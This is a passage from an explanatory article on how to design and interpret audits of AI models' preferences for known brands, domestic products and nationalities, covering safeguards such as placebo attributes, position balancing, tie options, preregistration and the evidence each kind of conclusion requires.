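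When the researchers put a different real brand on the page, the page ranked only 0.08 positions lower on average than it did with its own brand and the same invented product name, a difference that was not statistically significant. A less popular real brand still ranked 0.19 positions higher than an invented one, but a more popular real brand did not rank significantly higher than a less popular one. The models therefore seem to have favored brands simply for being known, although 24 questions may be too few to detect a small effect of popularity.

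Counting mentions in an observational part of the same study suggested a different conclusion, because three search assistants mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Popularity may help a model recall a brand without making the model rank it higher when the name is already provided.

Monaco and colleagues did not vary country of origin. They cite an audit by Betello and colleagues in which open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China favoured brands from their own regions, and stating the user's location could change the rankings. An auditor should therefore test the developer's country separately from the user's.

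### Seven safeguards

The crossed design separates brand from origin, but it can still produce false conclusions about both.

The first safeguard is a placebo attribute, such as a batch number that ends in 3 or 7. It keeps the auditor from concluding that the assistant responds to brands when it actually responds to any change in the text. Vohra and Ravikiran also divided names signalling the same race and sex into arbitrary groups, to measure the gap their design would report when no real one existed. A brand auditor could do the same with the invented names.

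Next, for each of the four labels, the labelled kettle should appear first in half the requests and second in the other half. Otherwise the auditor might mistake an advantage of being listed first for an advantage of the brand.

The assistant should also be free to say that the two kettles are equally good. Without that option, the auditor could conclude that the assistant prefers a brand when it was only forced to break a tie.

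A tie option changes what counts as chance. In *Qistas*, a protocol for testing how models treat social groups in Iraq, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) discuss questions with three possible answers: one person, another person or "cannot be determined". A model that always picks one of the two people at random would give the stereotyped answer half the time, so it would appear to favour the stereotype if the baseline were one third. They therefore count only the answers that name a person and compare the stereotyped share with one half. This leaves less data, so if a model names a person in 30 of 60 questions, the test can reliably detect a stereotyped share only if it is about 72 percent or more.

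An auditor needs several templates to avoid concluding that the assistant favours a brand in general when it does so under only one wording.

The auditor should then give the less favoured kettle a quality advantage that increases in small steps, for example by gradually lowering its price. Otherwise, the auditor might describe a tiebreaker as a strong preference. Chu and Hou found that models chose a real brand with clearly worse specifications in only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of trials. A new audit should use finer steps than theirs, since even their smallest step reversed most choices.

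A margin fixed in advance, here 5 points, keeps the auditor from concluding that a gap matters just because it is statistically significant.

Finally, a dated record of the model version prevents readers from assuming that an old result describes the model they are using now. Young and Matthews fixed the provider and numerical precision of every model they tested, and published the exchange for each request. Their two studies analysed 58,080 responses for $14.68 in API charges, so cost should not stop auditors from repeating a text-only audit when the model changes.

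### The verdict

Suppose the rates in the table stay the same with all these safeguards in place, counting a tie as half a choice for each kettle. Suppose also that the standard errors, calculated from the variation between templates, are 2.5 points for the brand and origin effects and 5 points for the interaction. The interaction has a larger standard error because it is a difference between two differences.

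| Effect | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | 23 | 18 to 28 |
| Origin | 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Interaction | 6 | −4 to 16 |

The first two intervals lie entirely above the margin of 5 points. If the placebo gap is within the margin, the auditor can conclude that this version of the assistant favours both known brands and domestic products, for requests like those tested. The auditor can't say whether home manufacture helps unknown brands more than known ones. Halving the standard error to find out would take about four times as many templates.

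The verdict applies to known brands as a group only if the audit used many known and invented names.

### Publishing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers can check that the auditor didn't choose the margin or the main comparison after seeing the results. Alseelawi and Aljumaily preregistered their protocol and write that they know of no earlier preregistered fairness benchmark for language models. Vohra and Ravikiran also fixed their primary test before collecting data.

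The Iraqi protocol also has a crossed design, combining pairs of social groups with two forms of Arabic, the standard language and the Iraqi dialect. One of its four hypotheses is an interaction: when requests are in dialect, models differ more in which group's requests they refuse. The protocol requires two complete runs of each model and treats a hypothesis as supported only if the result is significant in both.

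The plan also states how small an effect each test can detect. The main refusal test will have 50 pairs of requests. If a model refuses only one of the two requests in 15 of those pairs, the test has 80 percent power only when about 84 percent of those refusals fall on the same group. Stating this in advance makes it harder to present a null result as proof of equal treatment, but a claim that no important gap exists still needs an equivalence test.

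A matched design can easily go wrong. In the first check of the test questions, Alseelawi found that 24 of 25 template groups needed correction. Three prompts revealed what the test was measuring, for example by asking for answers "with the same depth and style". In five groups, the dialect versions were only placeholders, so the crossed part of the design did not exist yet. Aljumaily separately reviewed the same questions and accepted only four groups. The researchers have since rewritten and expanded the set, but they had not tested any model when they published the protocol in October 2026.

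Reporting standards are more developed than preregistration, but they mostly cover how to document a study. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, lists 14 items, each supported by more than two thirds of an expert panel, including the exact model version, the date of access, the settings and the full prompts. The checklist form, *GUIDE-LLM* (2026), covers bias assessment among other uses, and has researchers report whether they planned changes to their prompts or made them after seeing early results. It has no item for a hypothesis or margin fixed in advance, so an auditor could complete it and still have picked the largest of many gaps.

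Two earlier guides focus more on the conclusion. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends stating near the start of a paper what the study is meant to draw conclusions about. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a preregistration template and tells researchers to distinguish what a model did from any ability or trait they infer from it.

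Official guidance has concentrated on other kinds of test. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It does not cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a preference audit measures.

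### What each conclusion requires

To support a claim about ordinary use, an audit needs requests from real users, sent through the product they use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues extracted 2,528 real requests for buying advice from two public collections of chats. The people in these collections are unusually interested in technology, so the requests provide realistic wording but don't reliably show how common each kind of request is. Better data may become available in Europe because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings obligations on independent audits and data access for researchers.

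The auditor must also decide what counts as favouring a brand. When products were recommended on ChatGPT's website, 79 percent of answers included a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7 percent for Gemini. A brand could appear in as many answers as its rival and still be the stated pick far more often.

A conclusion about nationality preferences needs evidence from many tasks and cues. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points across several tasks, languages, models and kinds of prompt. They found that models preferred Western and wealthier countries, and that prompting in Chinese or Russian did not reduce the preference for the West. This is broad evidence about how models treat country names, but it doesn't establish how they treat people from those countries, whose nationality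 may be signaled by a personal name or a language instead.

Claiming that a developer steers users requires evidence of what caused the gap, as well as evidence that the gap exists. Lehr and colleagues showed that one line stating a model's identity can create a preference for its own company, so the developer may not have intended such a gap. An experiment that removes an instruction could show that the instruction causes the gap, but only internal documents or similar evidence could show that the developer intended it.

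The table gives the least evidence that would support each conclusion. Every row also requires a dated record of the model version.

| Conclusion | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This prompt shows a gap" | Matched versions of one prompt, with enough draws to rule out chance and balanced positions if the prompt lists options |
| "This product favours brand X in ordinary use" | A representative sample of real requests, repeated through the consumer version, with brand X and several equally known brands swapped on the same items |
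| "This model disfavours nationality Y" | Gaps in the same direction across several tasks, templates and cues for Y, compared with several other nationalities, on questions where nationality should not matter |
| "The developer steers users to its own products" | A gap in the consumer version that remains when product quality is equal, plus evidence that the developer's instructions, training or ranking rules cause it and that the developer intended this |
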